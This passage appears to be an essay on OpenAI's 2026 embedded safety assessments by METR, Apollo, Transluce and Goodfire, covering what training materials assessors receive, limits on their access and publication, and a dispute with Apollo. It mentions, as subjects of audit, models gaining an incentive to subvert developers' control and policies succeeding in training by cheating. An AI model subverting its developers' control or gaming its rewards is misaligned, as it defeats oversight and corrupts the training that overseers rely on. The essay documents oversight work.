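OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's general list of resources, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems. Each assessor receives what OpenAI considers necessary for its task. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo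 will examine, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, which comes closest to an audit of the training objective.

The specific lists for METR's and Apollo's first assessments, together with Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, cover some of what such an audit would need:

| Material | What an assessor could learn | Who receives it |
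|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints saved during training | When a habit appeared | METR, Apollo |
| Records of the policy's attempts | What it did during training | METR, Transluce |
| The reward for each attempt | Whether the reward favored a habit | Not named |
| Reward models and graders | How they score answers the policy never gave | Not named |
| Training environments | Whether a policy could succeed by cheating | Not named |

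OpenAI may still provide the last three. Source code could include environments and hand-written rewards, and the records of attempts may contain scores. But the published terms don't guarantee any of this. An assessor who had the attempts without their rewards could have counted goblins but not repeated OpenAI's audit.

The assessors' access and freedom to publish are also limited. Transluce has six weeks and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the OpenAI Foundation board's safety committee will receive its full findings. But Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions, so readers may learn whether it asked for access to rewards and was refused.

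In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The company replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would spend four months at OpenAI. By early December, the two organizations disagreed about what the pilot covered. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*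 (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

If Meinke is right, Apollo might still find an incentive to subvert control, but it could not rule one out in training it hadn't seen. It would also have trouble tracing a habit that spread from one model to the next, as the goblins did.
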